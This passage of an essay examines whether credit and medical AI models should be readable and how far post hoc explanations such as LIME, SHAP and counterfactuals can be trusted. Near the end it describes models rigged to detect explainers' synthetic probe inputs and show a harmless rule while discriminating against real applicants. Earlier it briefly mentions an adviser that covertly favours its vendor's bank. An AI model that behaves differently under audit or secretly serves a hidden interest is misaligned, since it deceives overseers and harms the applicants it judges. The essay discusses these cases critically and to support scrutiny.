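Rudin's technical argument depends on there being many good models. A bank has a limited number of past loans, and some defaults happen for reasons that no file records, such as a fire. Many different models will therefore fit the loans almost equally well. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If the set is large and varied, she expects at least one model in it to be simple enough to read.

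This is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one can be found. Rudin only suspects that large Rashomon sets are common, because very different methods often score about the same on the same data. The argument is also weaker where outcomes depend almost entirely on a complicated pattern. For example, chance has little to do with whether a photograph shows a sparrow, so a model that misses the pattern will do noticeably worse.

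A large Rashomon set also makes the bank's refusals harder to justify. If two models are equally accurate and only one refuses the joinery firm, the bank cannot cite accuracy as a reason for using that one. Rudin sees the variety as useful because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. The firm's owner might reply that the bank should then have to defend its choice of model.

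Her other argument comes from helping to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some of which went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the methods differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped the team find mistakes in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and correcting these improved the predictions considerably. Comparing methods on the same finished dataset would miss this benefit.

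### What tests on lending data found

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model of credit default and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and won a prize. She reports that interpretable models did as well as opaque ones on FICO's data. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one dataset, and Rudin was a contestant herself.

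Complex models have done better in later tests by FinRegLab, a non-profit that studies credit technology. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) used US credit bureau records to predict who would default on a credit card. They built two simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network with 44 inputs each, and two complex ones, a larger neural network and an XGBoost model with 652 inputs each. The complex models generally predicted better. But this is weak evidence of how much accuracy lenders would lose by using readable models, because the simple models had far fewer inputs and the team tuned them by trial and error, while using an automated search to find the complex models' best settings. The small neural network also isn't readable, even though it was one of the simple models.

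Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, compared logistic regression with XGBoost on data from 424,546 American consumers who opened credit accounts in 2018 and 2019, setting aside 107,789 of them for the final test. They used the same accuracy measure as Caruana did for pneumonia, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With credit bureau data, logistic regression scored 0.8653 and XGBoost scored 0.0178 higher. In a simulation of a lender that accepts only applicants with a risk below 3%, logistic regression approved 65.18% of all applicants and XGBoost approved 2.5 percentage points more. XGBoost also approved at least 9% fewer of the people who went on to default.

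A lender with 100,000 similar applicants, each asking for $10,000, would approve 65,180 of them with logistic regression and 67,680 with XGBoost, a difference of 2,500 loans and $25 million. If 400 of the borrowers approved by logistic regression defaulted, a 9% reduction with XGBoost would bring that to 364. If each good loan earned $200 a year and each default cost $6,000, the lender's yearly profit would be about $10.6 million with logistic regression and $11.3 million with XGBoost. The number of defaults, the earnings per loan and the cost per default are invented, but the example shows that a gap of 0.0178 can matter to a bank and to the 2,500 extra people who get loans.

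Nobody knows how much of that gain requires an opaque model. Zhao and Cochran compared XGBoost with logistic regression, the traditional method, and didn't test an explainable boosting machine. Some of XGBoost's advantage probably comes from curves that an additive model could also learn. On the pneumonia data, Caruana's additive model beat logistic regression by 0.014, nearly as much as the lending gap, but it might not do the same for loans.

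The test also had limits that affect both models. It included nobody whom every lender had turned down, and people with good credit were overrepresented. The test loans came from the same twelve months as the training loans, so the test can't show which model would hold up better in a recession.

### Broader comparisons

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024, published in a journal in 2026), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven of the newer additive models with seven common machine-learning models on twenty datasets, in 68,500 runs. They also looked at whether people could read the models' graphs. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability for data in tables. Buijsman cites four other studies that found no clear inverse relationship between the two.

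"No strict trade-off" means that readability doesn't always reduce accuracy. A readable model might still be less accurate on a particular bank's loans, and the bank would have to test one to find out.

The bank may have to try several readable models, too. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for a mathematical formula were among the best at predicting a quantity. No method was consistently ahead at choosing between two categories, such as default and repayment, and the size and shape of the data didn't help to predict which would do best. Methods designed to produce short models took much longer to train. The study didn't include opaque models, so it didn't measure how much accuracy a bank would lose by avoiding them.

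Opaque models have also improved since most of these studies. Tabular foundation models are neural networks that learn from many tables in advance and then apply what they learned to a new one. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, a post on the blog Mindful Modeler, reports that the second generation of these models won about 83% of comparisons on a benchmark that also included boosted trees and ordinary neural networks. A company runs the benchmark, and a win rate doesn't show how large the wins were. Still, a readable model that performs as well as XGBoost may now perform worse than the best opaque model.

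### Making institutions look for a readable model

Rudin suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. This would be hard to enforce, because a vendor could claim that its opaque model was slightly more accurate, and a regulator would have to decide whether the difference was real and whether it mattered.

Her second proposal is milder and probably better. Institutions that introduce an opaque model would have to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. A bank would then have to build a scorecard or an additive model, and the validator could see how much accuracy the network adds. Zhao and Cochran's test lacks this number, and a bank that had it might decide that the network isn't worth the trouble.

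Building a good readable model takes time and expertise, and Rudin admits that many organisations have no analysts who can do it. She answers that hiring analysts costs less than using a flawed model for high-stakes decisions. This is convincing for a large lender, but a small bank would probably have to buy its model from a vendor. Vendors that charge for each prediction have little reason to sell a scorecard that their customers could copy onto a sheet of paper. The only solution Rudin sees is regulation, perhaps combined with one-off payments to people who develop readable models and publish them.

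Applicants may also try to game a model they can read. The joinery firm's owner, for example, could lose a point just by moving payday. Rudin replies that a system people can game was probably badly designed, and that the way to get a better score should be to become a better borrower. The bank could follow this advice by using the average balance over the month instead of the month-end balance. But better measures aren't always available, and a bank may prefer to prevent gaming by keeping some of its factors secret.

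### Images, text and open-ended advice

Scorecards and additive models need inputs that mean something on their own, such as whether debts exceed half of yearly sales. The brightness of one pixel in a scan has no such meaning, so a doctor would learn nothing from a separate curve for each of a million pixels.

Rudin and her colleagues have also built image models that show which examples they used to classify a picture. During training, the network picks out typical parts of its training pictures, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then classifies a new picture by adding up how closely parts of that picture resemble these examples. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the opaque networks they were based on. But a neural network still measures the resemblance, and nobody can read that part of the calculation. A doctor could see that the model had matched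 a shadow on a scan to an earlier tumour without knowing what the two had in common.

Language models are further from being readable. In November 2025 researchers at OpenAI described small language models in which they had forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each unit was connected to only a few others. They could trace how the models did some simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text in computer code. These tasks are far simpler than reading a loan file and giving advice. Making the models easier to trace also made them less capable, and the researchers had trouble keeping larger ones understandable.

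A bank could instead use a language model only to fill in the scorecard. The model would read the joinery firm's accounts and report the debts, sales and month-end balances, and the officer could check each figure against the page it came from. The scorecard would then produce the estimate. This keeps the final step readable, but the bank loses anything the language model might have found that the scorecard doesn't cover.

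Readable formulas exist even for setting interest rates. The economist John Taylor proposed one in 1993 that takes 2%, adds the inflation rate, adds half of the amount by which inflation exceeds 2%, and adds half of the percentage by which the economy's output is above its normal level. With inflation at 3% and output at its normal level, the formula gives a rate of 5.5%. Central banks consult rules like this but don't follow them mechanically, because their committees have to consider things the formula leaves out, such as a banking crisis or a war. A central bank would want an advanced AI adviser mainly for help with such things, and a formula with two inputs can't provide that help.

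## The case for justifying the decision or the use instead of the model

If no readable model can do a job, an institution could keep its opaque model and justify how it uses the model instead, or make sure that a person can explain each final decision. A regulator could also demand fuller explanations for some uses than for others. One can accept any of these proposals and reject the rest, though people often confuse them.

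### The "bait and switch"

The case rests partly on a criticism of laws that require explanations. Babic and Cohen (2023) argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* that people who rely on such laws expect the actual reasons for a decision and get a substitute. A 2022 Canadian bill, which lapsed in 2025, would have entitled people to "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction." If the model were opaque, an institution would usually fit a second, simpler model to the opaque model's outputs and report the factors that drive the simpler one.

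Babic and Cohen object that these explanations aren't unique. Analysts have to choose how simple the second model should be and how closely it should match the first, and neither choice has a mathematically correct answer. Two analysts could therefore give the owner of the joinery firm different reasons for the same 12%. The explanations are also "insincere-by-design", because a method applied after the fact won't necessarily find what caused the network's output. If the owner pays off debts because the letter mentioned them, the network may still rate his firm as too risky. He also can't tell whether to resent the refusal, since blame usually depends on somebody's actual reasons.

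This criticism applies more strongly to methods that fit a stand-in model than to cases where the bank changes one figure in the file and reruns the original network.

Babic and Cohen would prefer institutions to use readable models and admit openly that some of these are less accurate. But readable models work badly on images, genetic data and long texts. For these, Babic, Cohen and Julian Savulescu propose a different kind of reason.

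### Tom's place in the queue

Babic and colleagues argue that people can trust a reliable model they don't understand if someone can ethically defend how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. They call this justifiability. Because they require this defense as well as reliability, they ask for more than a reliabilist would.

The main example in this argument is Tom, who needs a kidney and learns that a model has placed him low in the queue. A list of the inputs that lowered his ranking wouldn't tell him whether it is fair. To justify the ranking, the hospital would compare how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how many healthy years he would gain with the same facts about other patients. It might also exclude some considerations, such as race or religion, whatever the results.

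Suppose the queue has 100 patients. Fifty are white, in their fifties and in poor health, and fifty are Black, in their twenties and in good health. The white patients have the first fifty places, and Tom, who is Black, is 57th. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this order, and they can say so without knowing anything about the model. They add that a coin flip could have produced the same queue, and that some people think a random procedure is fair whatever its outcome. But a fair lottery would put all the white patients first only about once in 10²⁹ tries, so the queue would be strong evidence that something other than a fair lottery produced it.

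They don't decide in general whether to judge the procedure or the results. A lottery might be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency and wrong for kidneys in ordinary times.

Understanding a model isn't enough to make it acceptable. Babic and colleagues imagine an organ-allocation program that anyone can read and that is fair except for one rule. The rule cuts people's chances of getting an organ by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. People would trust the program less once they understood how it worked.

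Sometimes, though, a justification depends on what the model responds to. In another of their examples, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. The hospital may be able to defend its rule if the white patients really are sicker, but probably not if its measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients. It has to find out which is true before it can justify the rule, and it could do so by examining some of the refused patients again, without inspecting the model's inner workings.

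Babic and colleagues think only some outputs need a justification. They would not require one for individual trades by a high-speed trading program, but would consider a justification close to a right when an institution distributes scarce medical care. For cases between these two, people could apply for a justification, much as they can appeal against a ruling. Babic and colleagues also want humans to write the justifications, because they doubt that software can choose between competing values.

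### What an appeal court reviews

Babic and colleagues compare this with the work of appeal courts. An American federal appeal judge normally accepts the facts as the trial court found them. She looks for legal errors and checks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound. She doesn't investigate his motives, even if she suspects that he favours the police because he used to be a prosecutor. They argue that the law can likewise review a model's outputs without examining how the model works internally.

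The comparison is imperfect because a trial judge gives his own reasons and has to defend them, while somebody at the hospital would write Tom's justification afterwards, for an output she had no part in producing. In *Chenery*, the US Supreme Court allowed appeal courts to uphold a lower court's correct decision even if the lower court gave a wrong reason, but it didn't allow the same for an agency's decision. So a justification written afterwards wouldn't save a benefits office's decision, just as it couldn't replace the real reasons in an American bank's refusal letter.

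Babic and colleagues admit one exception: an appeal court would care about the trial judge's motives if he had taken a bribe. The adviser that always favours its vendor's bank is a lot like a bribed judge, and a review of its stated reasons alone would not reveal the problem.

### A good policy and a wronged applicant

In 2021 Michele Loi, Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò proposed a related duty they called design publicity. As Buijsman describes it, institutions would publish what a system is for, how its designers made that purpose measurable, and how well the system achieves it. The joinery firm's bank might publish its definition of default, its 8% limit, the network's error rates for different kinds of firm and the share of appeals that succeed. The owner could then challenge the 8% limit, which a list of inputs wouldn't help him do.

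But a defensible policy can still treat a particular applicant wrongly. If the network's estimates are accurate, 88 of every 100 firms it gives a 12% risk of default would repay their loans. The bank can defend refusing all 100 because the losses on the other 12 would be too high, but the owner's firm is probably one of the 88. That may be unavoidable when lending under uncertainty. It is worse if the 12% rests on a mistake about his firm. Buijsman points out that such mistakes can happen without making the whole system unacceptable, and that published goals and error rates do little to help the applicant find them.

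The bank could answer by having someone review the firm's file afresh. That person would make their own decision about the firm, and the reasons they gave would be for that decision.

### Robbins's catch

Robbins (2019) argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that we should require explanations for decisions rather than for whoever or whatever makes them. He asks his daughter why she hit her brother, but he doesn't mind if she has no idea why she suddenly started dancing. It would be strange to require children to be explicable in general. Similarly, a bank that locks a credit card over a suspicious payment doesn't have to explain its fraud model to the customer, because she can confirm the payment herself. The bank does owe an explanation when it refuses a loan, because the refusal can harm someone.

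Robbins would give the explanation to the credit officer, since it is supposed to let her decide whether to accept or overrule the output. An applicant who hears that his debts were high usually can't judge whether they were high enough to justify a refusal.

But suppose the explanation shows that the network marked a firm down because its owner is short. The officer can reject this reason only because she already knows that height is not an acceptable one. If she knows which reasons are acceptable, Robbins argues, the bank can write them into an ordinary program and doesn't need machine learning. If she doesn't know, she can't judge from the explanation whether the refusal was justified. An unfamiliar reason might turn out to be a discovery, such as an eye colour that indicates a disease, but doctors would have to test it first and could then add it to an ordinary program. Robbins concludes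 that machine learning shouldn't be used for any decision that requires an explanation.

Babic and colleagues reply that people can know which factors should count without knowing how much weight each deserves. A law school might decide to admit students only on college grades and admission test scores, and still need data to find the best way to combine them. This is a good argument for machine learning but a poor one for opaque models, because a readable model can also learn the weights. Robbins also seems to assume that the officer needs a complete list of good reasons before she can recognise a bad one. The pneumonia doctors had no such list but still saw that the asthma rule was dangerous.

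Robbins accepts opaque models for many tasks where he thinks they can't do harm. One example is a program that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. He reports that it was 93% accurate, against 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. If it misses a case, he says, the caller is no worse off than without it. He concedes in a footnote that this may be wrong, because operators might come to assume that nothing is the matter unless the program alerts them. On these figures, operators who always deferred to the program would still do better than operators working alone, but some callers whose cardiac arrest an operator would have recognised might die.

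### Giving the opaque model another job

Buijsman also wants people to be able to explain the decision, but he would let opaque systems contribute even to serious decisions, as long as the output isn't more or less the same as the decision.

One of his examples is a tool for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the doctor's uncertainty, and she makes the diagnosis from the test results. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, an AI system replaced one of the two radiologists who normally read each scan. The system and the remaining radiologist worked independently, and either could flag a woman for follow-up. This detected more cancers and saved work, and the final diagnosis didn't depend on the AI. At a health insurer, a model scores claims and the company automatically pays the high-scoring ones. Nobody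 demands reasons for these payments. An employee examines the remaining claims without the model's help and can explain every rejection.

The joinery firm's bank could copy the insurer. Suppose 1,000 firms apply each month and the network puts 600 of them below the 8% limit. The bank lends to 570 of these immediately and sends the other 30, chosen at random, to its credit officers as a check, along with the 400 riskier files. The officers see the accounts but not the network's estimates.

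The joinery firm, at 12%, is among the 400. The loan officer refuses the loan because the firm's largest customer went bankrupt. This reason is true and her own, and the owner can respond to it, perhaps by showing her a contract with a new customer.

An American bank might still have to explain the network. Under the commentary on Regulation B, when a score doesn't settle an application and a person then turns it down, the bank's notice must give reasons from both the score and the person's assessment. Such a bank would probably do better to follow the example of the sepsis tool. The network wouldn't score the firm, and would only suggest what the officer should ask for, such as a list of the firm's largest customers.

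The officers may also drift into deferring to the network. Even without seeing an estimate, an officer can guess that the network rated a file as risky and be right 93% of the time, since 400 of her 430 files were rated that way. Mixing in 400 safe files would make the rating hard to guess but nearly double the officers' work. If the bank later shows them the estimates to save time, they could defer much more. Buijsman cites an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with an AI system's help. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate put in less effort and did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate.

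The bank could watch for this by tracking the share of the 400 risky files that its officers approve. If that share fell from 40% to 5% while the applicants stayed much the same, the officers would probably have stopped deciding for themselves.

Independence is also a drawback if the officers predict defaults less well than the network, because the bank then loses accuracy on the 400 firms where it most needs it. Buijsman's proposal suits institutions whose people have time for the task and are good at it, as radiologists are at reading scans. It is much less useful when the AI system can do something that nobody on the staff can.

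### Explanation in proportion to risk

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would still require the model itself to be explained, but would require more explanation for some models than for others. Banks already rate their models by risk, and the proposal would set a required level of explanation for each rating. The standard would be highest where customers or regulators are likely to want reasons, or where errors would be expensive. A loan model would need much more explanation than a program that searches the bank's internal documents.

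For critical decisions, a bank might have to use a readable model or apply several explanation methods to an opaque one. Its developers might also have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one by showing how much better it performs in various scenarios.

The most controversial part of the proposal is a waiver for models that fall short of the standard. A regulator could allow such a model if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones, the gap in explanation is limited, and the bank adds safeguards. One safeguard is frequent stability testing, partly by outsiders. A tester might change the joinery firm's yearly sales by €1 and check that the estimate stays near 12%. The bank would also need human oversight and a circuit breaker that automatically halts the model in extreme conditions, such as when it approves 90% of one day's applicants instead of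 the usual 60%. For the riskiest uses, the bank would have to be ready to stop using the model quickly, which in practice means keeping a replacement available.

Models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold would face a further limit. Capital is the money, mostly from shareholders, that absorbs a bank's losses, and a model that underestimates risk lets the bank hold too little of it. The international Basel III rules therefore include an output floor, which keeps the requirement from falling below 72.5% of the figure given by the standard formula. If the standard formula requires €800 million and the bank's own models require only €400 million, the bank must hold €580 million. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a stricter floor for complex AI models, or allowing them only for some types of lending. At a hypothetical floor of 85%, the bank would have to hold €680 million.

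A floor is attractive because it limits the damage from a mistake nobody has found. The waiver is harder to defend, because it favours the models that are hardest to examine. A bank would earn the waiver with good test results, but the pneumonia models had those too. Regulators would also struggle to tell a limited gap from a large one, since Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that no accepted measure shows whether an explanation is correct or complete. A circuit breaker reacts to sudden changes, so it wouldn't stop a network that had been wrong about restaurants from the start.

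Regulators could tighten the waiver by adding Rudin's requirement that the bank report how well readable models do on the same task. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some experts doubt whether complex models always predict better.

Even a strict waiver would protect the bank better than its applicants. Extra capital can absorb the bank's losses if the network underestimates risk, but it can't help the joinery firm if the network overestimates the firm's risk and the firm doesn't get its cutting machine.

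## Whether methods that explain a model from outside can be trusted

An American bank with an opaque network needs post hoc methods for its refusal letters, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that these methods can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading. How much this matters depends on what the bank wants to know, because the three most common methods provide different kinds of information.

### LIME

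*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for approximating any model near a single case. For the joinery firm, LIME would make perhaps 5,000 copies of its file, slightly altering the balances, debts and years in business, and run the network on each one. It would then fit a simple model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the real file. The simple model is usually a sum in which each input is multiplied by its own number. If the number for debts were 0.3, the network's estimate would rise by roughly 0.3 percentage points for each extra €1,000 of debt, at least for firms very similar to this one.

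Someone has to set how closely a firm must resemble the joinery firm to count in the simple model. With a narrow setting, the simple model describes only firms almost identical to the joinery firm, but with a wide one it averages over firms that the network treats quite differently. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) note in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that LIME's results depend on this setting and on the number of copies, though researchers have found principled ways to choose the setting.

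### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a method from game theory that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among the people who earned it. SHAP takes the gap between a model's output for one applicant and its average output for a reference group, and divides it among the model's inputs.

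Suppose a woman applies for a personal loan, and a network that uses only her income and debts estimates her risk of default at 30%. The average estimate for the reference group is 10%. When the program keeps her income but replaces her debts with those of people in the reference group, the average estimate is 16%. When it keeps her debts and replaces her income instead, the average is 14%.

| Facts taken from her file | Estimate, first reference group | Estimate, second reference group |
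|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 6% |
| Income only | 16% | 8% |
| Debts only | 14% | 20% |
| Both | 30% | 30% |

With the first group, if the program adds her income first, the estimate rises by 6 points, and her debts then add 14. If it adds her debts first, they add 4 points and her income then adds 16. SHAP averages the two orders, so income gets (6 + 16)/2 = 11 points and debts get (14 + 4)/2 = 9. Together they make up the 20-point gap, and the bank would name her income as the main reason.

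For a model with n inputs, the share of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out j. The value v(S) is the average estimate when the program takes the inputs in S from the applicant's file and the rest from the reference group. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j, and the second is how much adding j to S changes the average estimate. With two inputs, the first bracket is always one half. With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets, so explanation programs usually rely on sampling or shortcuts.

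Lundberg and Lee proved that only one method of this general type has a certain set of desirable properties, but somebody still has to choose the reference group. With the second group in the table, her income adds 2 or 10 points depending on the order, for an average of 6, and her debts add 22 or 14, for an average of 18. The network still gives her 30% and the bank still refuses her. Although neither calculation contains a mistake, the main reason is now her debts, which count three times as much as her income.

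### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have changed the outcome, so that they could understand a decision, contest it or do better next time. A program looks for the altered file x′ that is closest to the real file x and that the bank would accept:

minimise distance(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≤ 8%

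Here f is the network's estimate and 8% is the bank's limit. The program might find that the joinery firm would have got its loan if its debts had been 15% lower. Unlike a SHAP value, this finding is easy to check, because the bank can run the altered file through the network and see whether the estimate is below 8%.

It is rarely the only answer, though. The network might also have approved the firm with three more years in business, or with slightly lower debts and slightly higher balances. Which change is smallest depends on how many euros of debt count as equal to one year of trading. Bordt and colleagues looked for counterfactuals in a well-known set of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 facts about each. With an ordinary opaque model, they found more than 100 for every applicant, any of which a bank could truthfully send.

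### Which applicants to compare with

The reference group can also change the explanation in more realistic credit models. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated a lender and looked at one refused applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on a debt and was using 53% of his available revolving credit, such as credit cards. When he was compared with a broad sample of people who had barely passed, the main reason for his score was his missed payments. When he was compared with barely passing applicants whose payment histories were more like his, it was his use of revolving credit, because they used only 27% of theirs on average.

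The commentary on Regulation B allows lenders to compare a rejected applicant with applicants who barely passed or with everyone who applied. So two lenders with the same model could both follow the commentary and give the same person different principal reasons.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that some reference groups suit a refusal letter better than others. They studied a procedure that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in such letters. It uses a version of SHAP that compares the applicant with a single approved profile instead of a group. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated it with a profile that was better than about three quarters of applicants on every input. Shanklin and colleagues would prefer a profile close to the approval threshold, because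 the letter should explain why the bank refused the applicant instead of approving him and help him see where he fell short.

This sensible rule would remove much of the arbitrariness in the two-group example, but it doesn't solve a second problem that Shanklin and colleagues found. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of credit together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, while either one alone has no effect. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Wells Fargo procedure splits the joint effect, assigning 2 to the short history and 2 to the heavy use, so a letter with two reasons would mention missed payments and recent applications. But correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either fact in the letter. If that figure was a clerk's mistake, the letter would give the applicant no reason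 to check it.

One could instead rank each fact by how much the score would improve if only that fact changed. This fails when either of two bad facts is enough to trigger the same penalty, because changing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear in the letter. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule that handles both cases. Neither does Regulation B, which requires the real principal reasons but doesn't say how to divide a joint effect.

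### When the methods disagree

In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 21 of 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies said they had often found that two of these methods gave different explanations of the same prediction. One described a loan refusal in which one method counted a bankruptcy against the applicant and another counted it in his favour.

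Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on eight models and four datasets. One dataset, from the criminal risk tool COMPAS, had only seven facts about each defendant. Even so, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the facts in partly opposite orders. The disagreement was generally worse on the German loan data, perhaps because there were more facts to rank. It was worse still for a model that sorted news stories by topic, where most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which regions of photographs mattered.

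Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Some of the six measure the effect of a tiny change to an input, while SHAP measures the difference from a reference group, and an input can matter a lot by one measure and little by the other. But many of the data scientists expected the methods to agree on the most important inputs. In a follow-up study, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

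The measures for choosing the more faithful explanation also conflict. One common test keeps only the facts that the explanation names, replaces the rest with neutral values, and checks whether the output stays high. Another replaces the named facts and checks whether the output falls. Suppose a network's estimate starts at 10% and rises by 14 points if a firm has missed a payment, has an unpaid court judgment, or both, and by another 6 points if it has high debts. A firm with all three problems gets 30%. In the first test, keeping only the missed payment gives 24% and keeping only the debts gives 16%, so the missed payment looks like the better explanation. In the second, replacing the missed payment leaves the estimate at 30% because of the court judgment, while replacing the debts lowers it to 24%, so the debts look like the better explanation.

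Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests and a third can rank explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that nobody can judge faithfulness without deciding what the explanation is supposed to claim. That makes it hard for a supervisor to require, say, "90% faithful" explanations from every bank.

In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Dickerson and colleagues (2023) instead train the network itself so that explanation methods agree about it more often. The bank would then less often have to choose between conflicting explanations. But two methods could agree on a reason that is wrong and misleads the owner.

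### Equally good models, different reasons

Explanations can also change when a bank retrains its model. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 XGBoost models on the same records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, varying only the random numbers that the software used during training. The models were almost equally accurate, scoring between 0.774 and 0.781 on the measure used for the pneumonia models. SHAP ranked the most and least important inputs consistently, but its ranking of those in between varied from model to model.

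A refusal letter usually gives up to four reasons, so the first might stay the same while the third or fourth depends on a random number. But Lin and Wang ranked inputs across the whole dataset and didn't test the reasons for individual refusals. The differences may also come from the models rather than from SHAP, because two equally accurate models can use different facts, and a faithful method should then give different answers.

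Bordt and colleagues found the same thing with models of different types. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but even when they agreed about a patient, SHAP could give quite different reasons. On the German loan data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another. This matters to the joinery firm's owner because he may need a year to cut his debts by 15%, and by then the bank may have a new model with different requirements.

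### What a share of the credit leaves out

A SHAP value doesn't show whether changing an input would improve the result, though a borrower whose bank says that high debts were the main reason for refusal will probably assume that lower debts would help. Suppose two networks estimate a firm's risk of default from its debts alone, and both give an average estimate of 10%. A firm with debts equal to 60% of its yearly sales gets 20% from each, and SHAP must assign the whole 10-point gap to debts in both cases. In one network, the estimate keeps rising as debts rise. In the other, it peaks at 50% of sales and then falls, perhaps because only firms with wealthy backers had ever borrowed more than that. Cutting the firm's debts from 60% to 50% of sales would therefore lower its estimated risk in the first network but raise it in the second.

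Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) turned this into a general proof in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They considered someone who sees only the attribution and has to work out whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. Suppose she recognises models where it rises with probability a, and models where it falls with probability b. For neural networks and similarly flexible models, the theorem states that in the worst case

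a + b ≤ 1

Someone could get a total of exactly 1 by tossing a coin. The proof covers any method whose shares add up to the gap and which treats each input separately when the model does. This includes SHAP, which meets both conditions, but not LIME.

A worst case may be rare in practice, so the researchers also ran experiments. For each of eight datasets, they trained ten neural networks and picked 20 cases. They changed one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range and compared the actual change in the output with the change the attribution suggested. SHAP did little better than chance. LIME and some other methods that rely only on the area around the case could do better on simple tables of data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

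Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model more directly, by lowering the debts in the file and running the model again, as many times as necessary, to see what happens when debts fall. SHAP works well for some simple models, such as those that only add up weighted inputs. A lender can also train its network so that the estimate never falls as debts rise, and then it knows the direction of the effect without using an attribution method.

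*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that giving each input its own share can fail even for very simple functions if a single group of inputs is correlated, but giving shares to whole groups can succeed. Some credit researchers, such as Sudjianto and Burakov, already group inputs for practical reasons. They treat a borrower's card balance, credit limit and percentage of credit used as one factor, because changing only one of these would describe a borrower who couldn't exist.

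### When the bank chooses its own explanation

Bordt and colleagues point out that the bank may not want to get the explanation right. They call a setting cooperative if everyone wants the same thing from an explanation, as when engineers are looking for a fault in their own model. A loan refusal is adversarial. The owner might use the explanation to challenge the bank, so the bank would rather give him one he can't challenge.

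A dishonest bank or vendor could build a model to mislead these methods, as *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed using biased models. Both methods run the model on invented files, many of which look unlike any real applicant's. A vendor could therefore make a model that refuses firms from a poor district when a file looks real, but follows a harmless rule when it looks invented. LIME and SHAP would mostly describe the harmless rule, even though the model would discriminate against every real applicant from the district. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence, and Bordt and colleagues accept that an auditor who could read the code might catch some of these tricks.

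Most banks could get a favorable explanation without cheating. They could choose between LIME and SHAP, adjust the settings, or pick a different reference group or an equally accurate model, and each choice could be defensible. In a simple example with two groups of people, Bordt and colleagues switched SHAP's reference group from one group to everybody, and this moved nearly all of the credit from one input to the other. Checking that an explanation looks plausible isn't much of a safeguard either. When they trained a model on randomly shuffled breast cancer diagnoses, so that it had nothing real to learn, its SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart from those of a model that was 96% accurate.

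They add that outside examiners have little use for the bank's explanations. To check whether an explanation matches the model, an examiner must be able to run the model on files she chooses. But if she can do that, she can test the model directly for discrimination or strange behaviour, without relying on the bank's explanation.

This is persuasive for supervisors, who can demand access, but it doesn't help the owner, who can't run the bank's network and has only the letter. Bordt and colleagues also go too far when they say that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision. The question of whether the network would still have refused the firm with debts 15% lower has one true answer. The phrase "the principal reason" has several possible meanings, and a regulator could choose one. If every lender had to use the same method, with a reference group near the approval line,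 a bank could no longer try different methods after each refusal to find a convenient explanation. It could still prefer a model whose explanations tend to look harmless, but it would have to choose the model before it knew who would complain.

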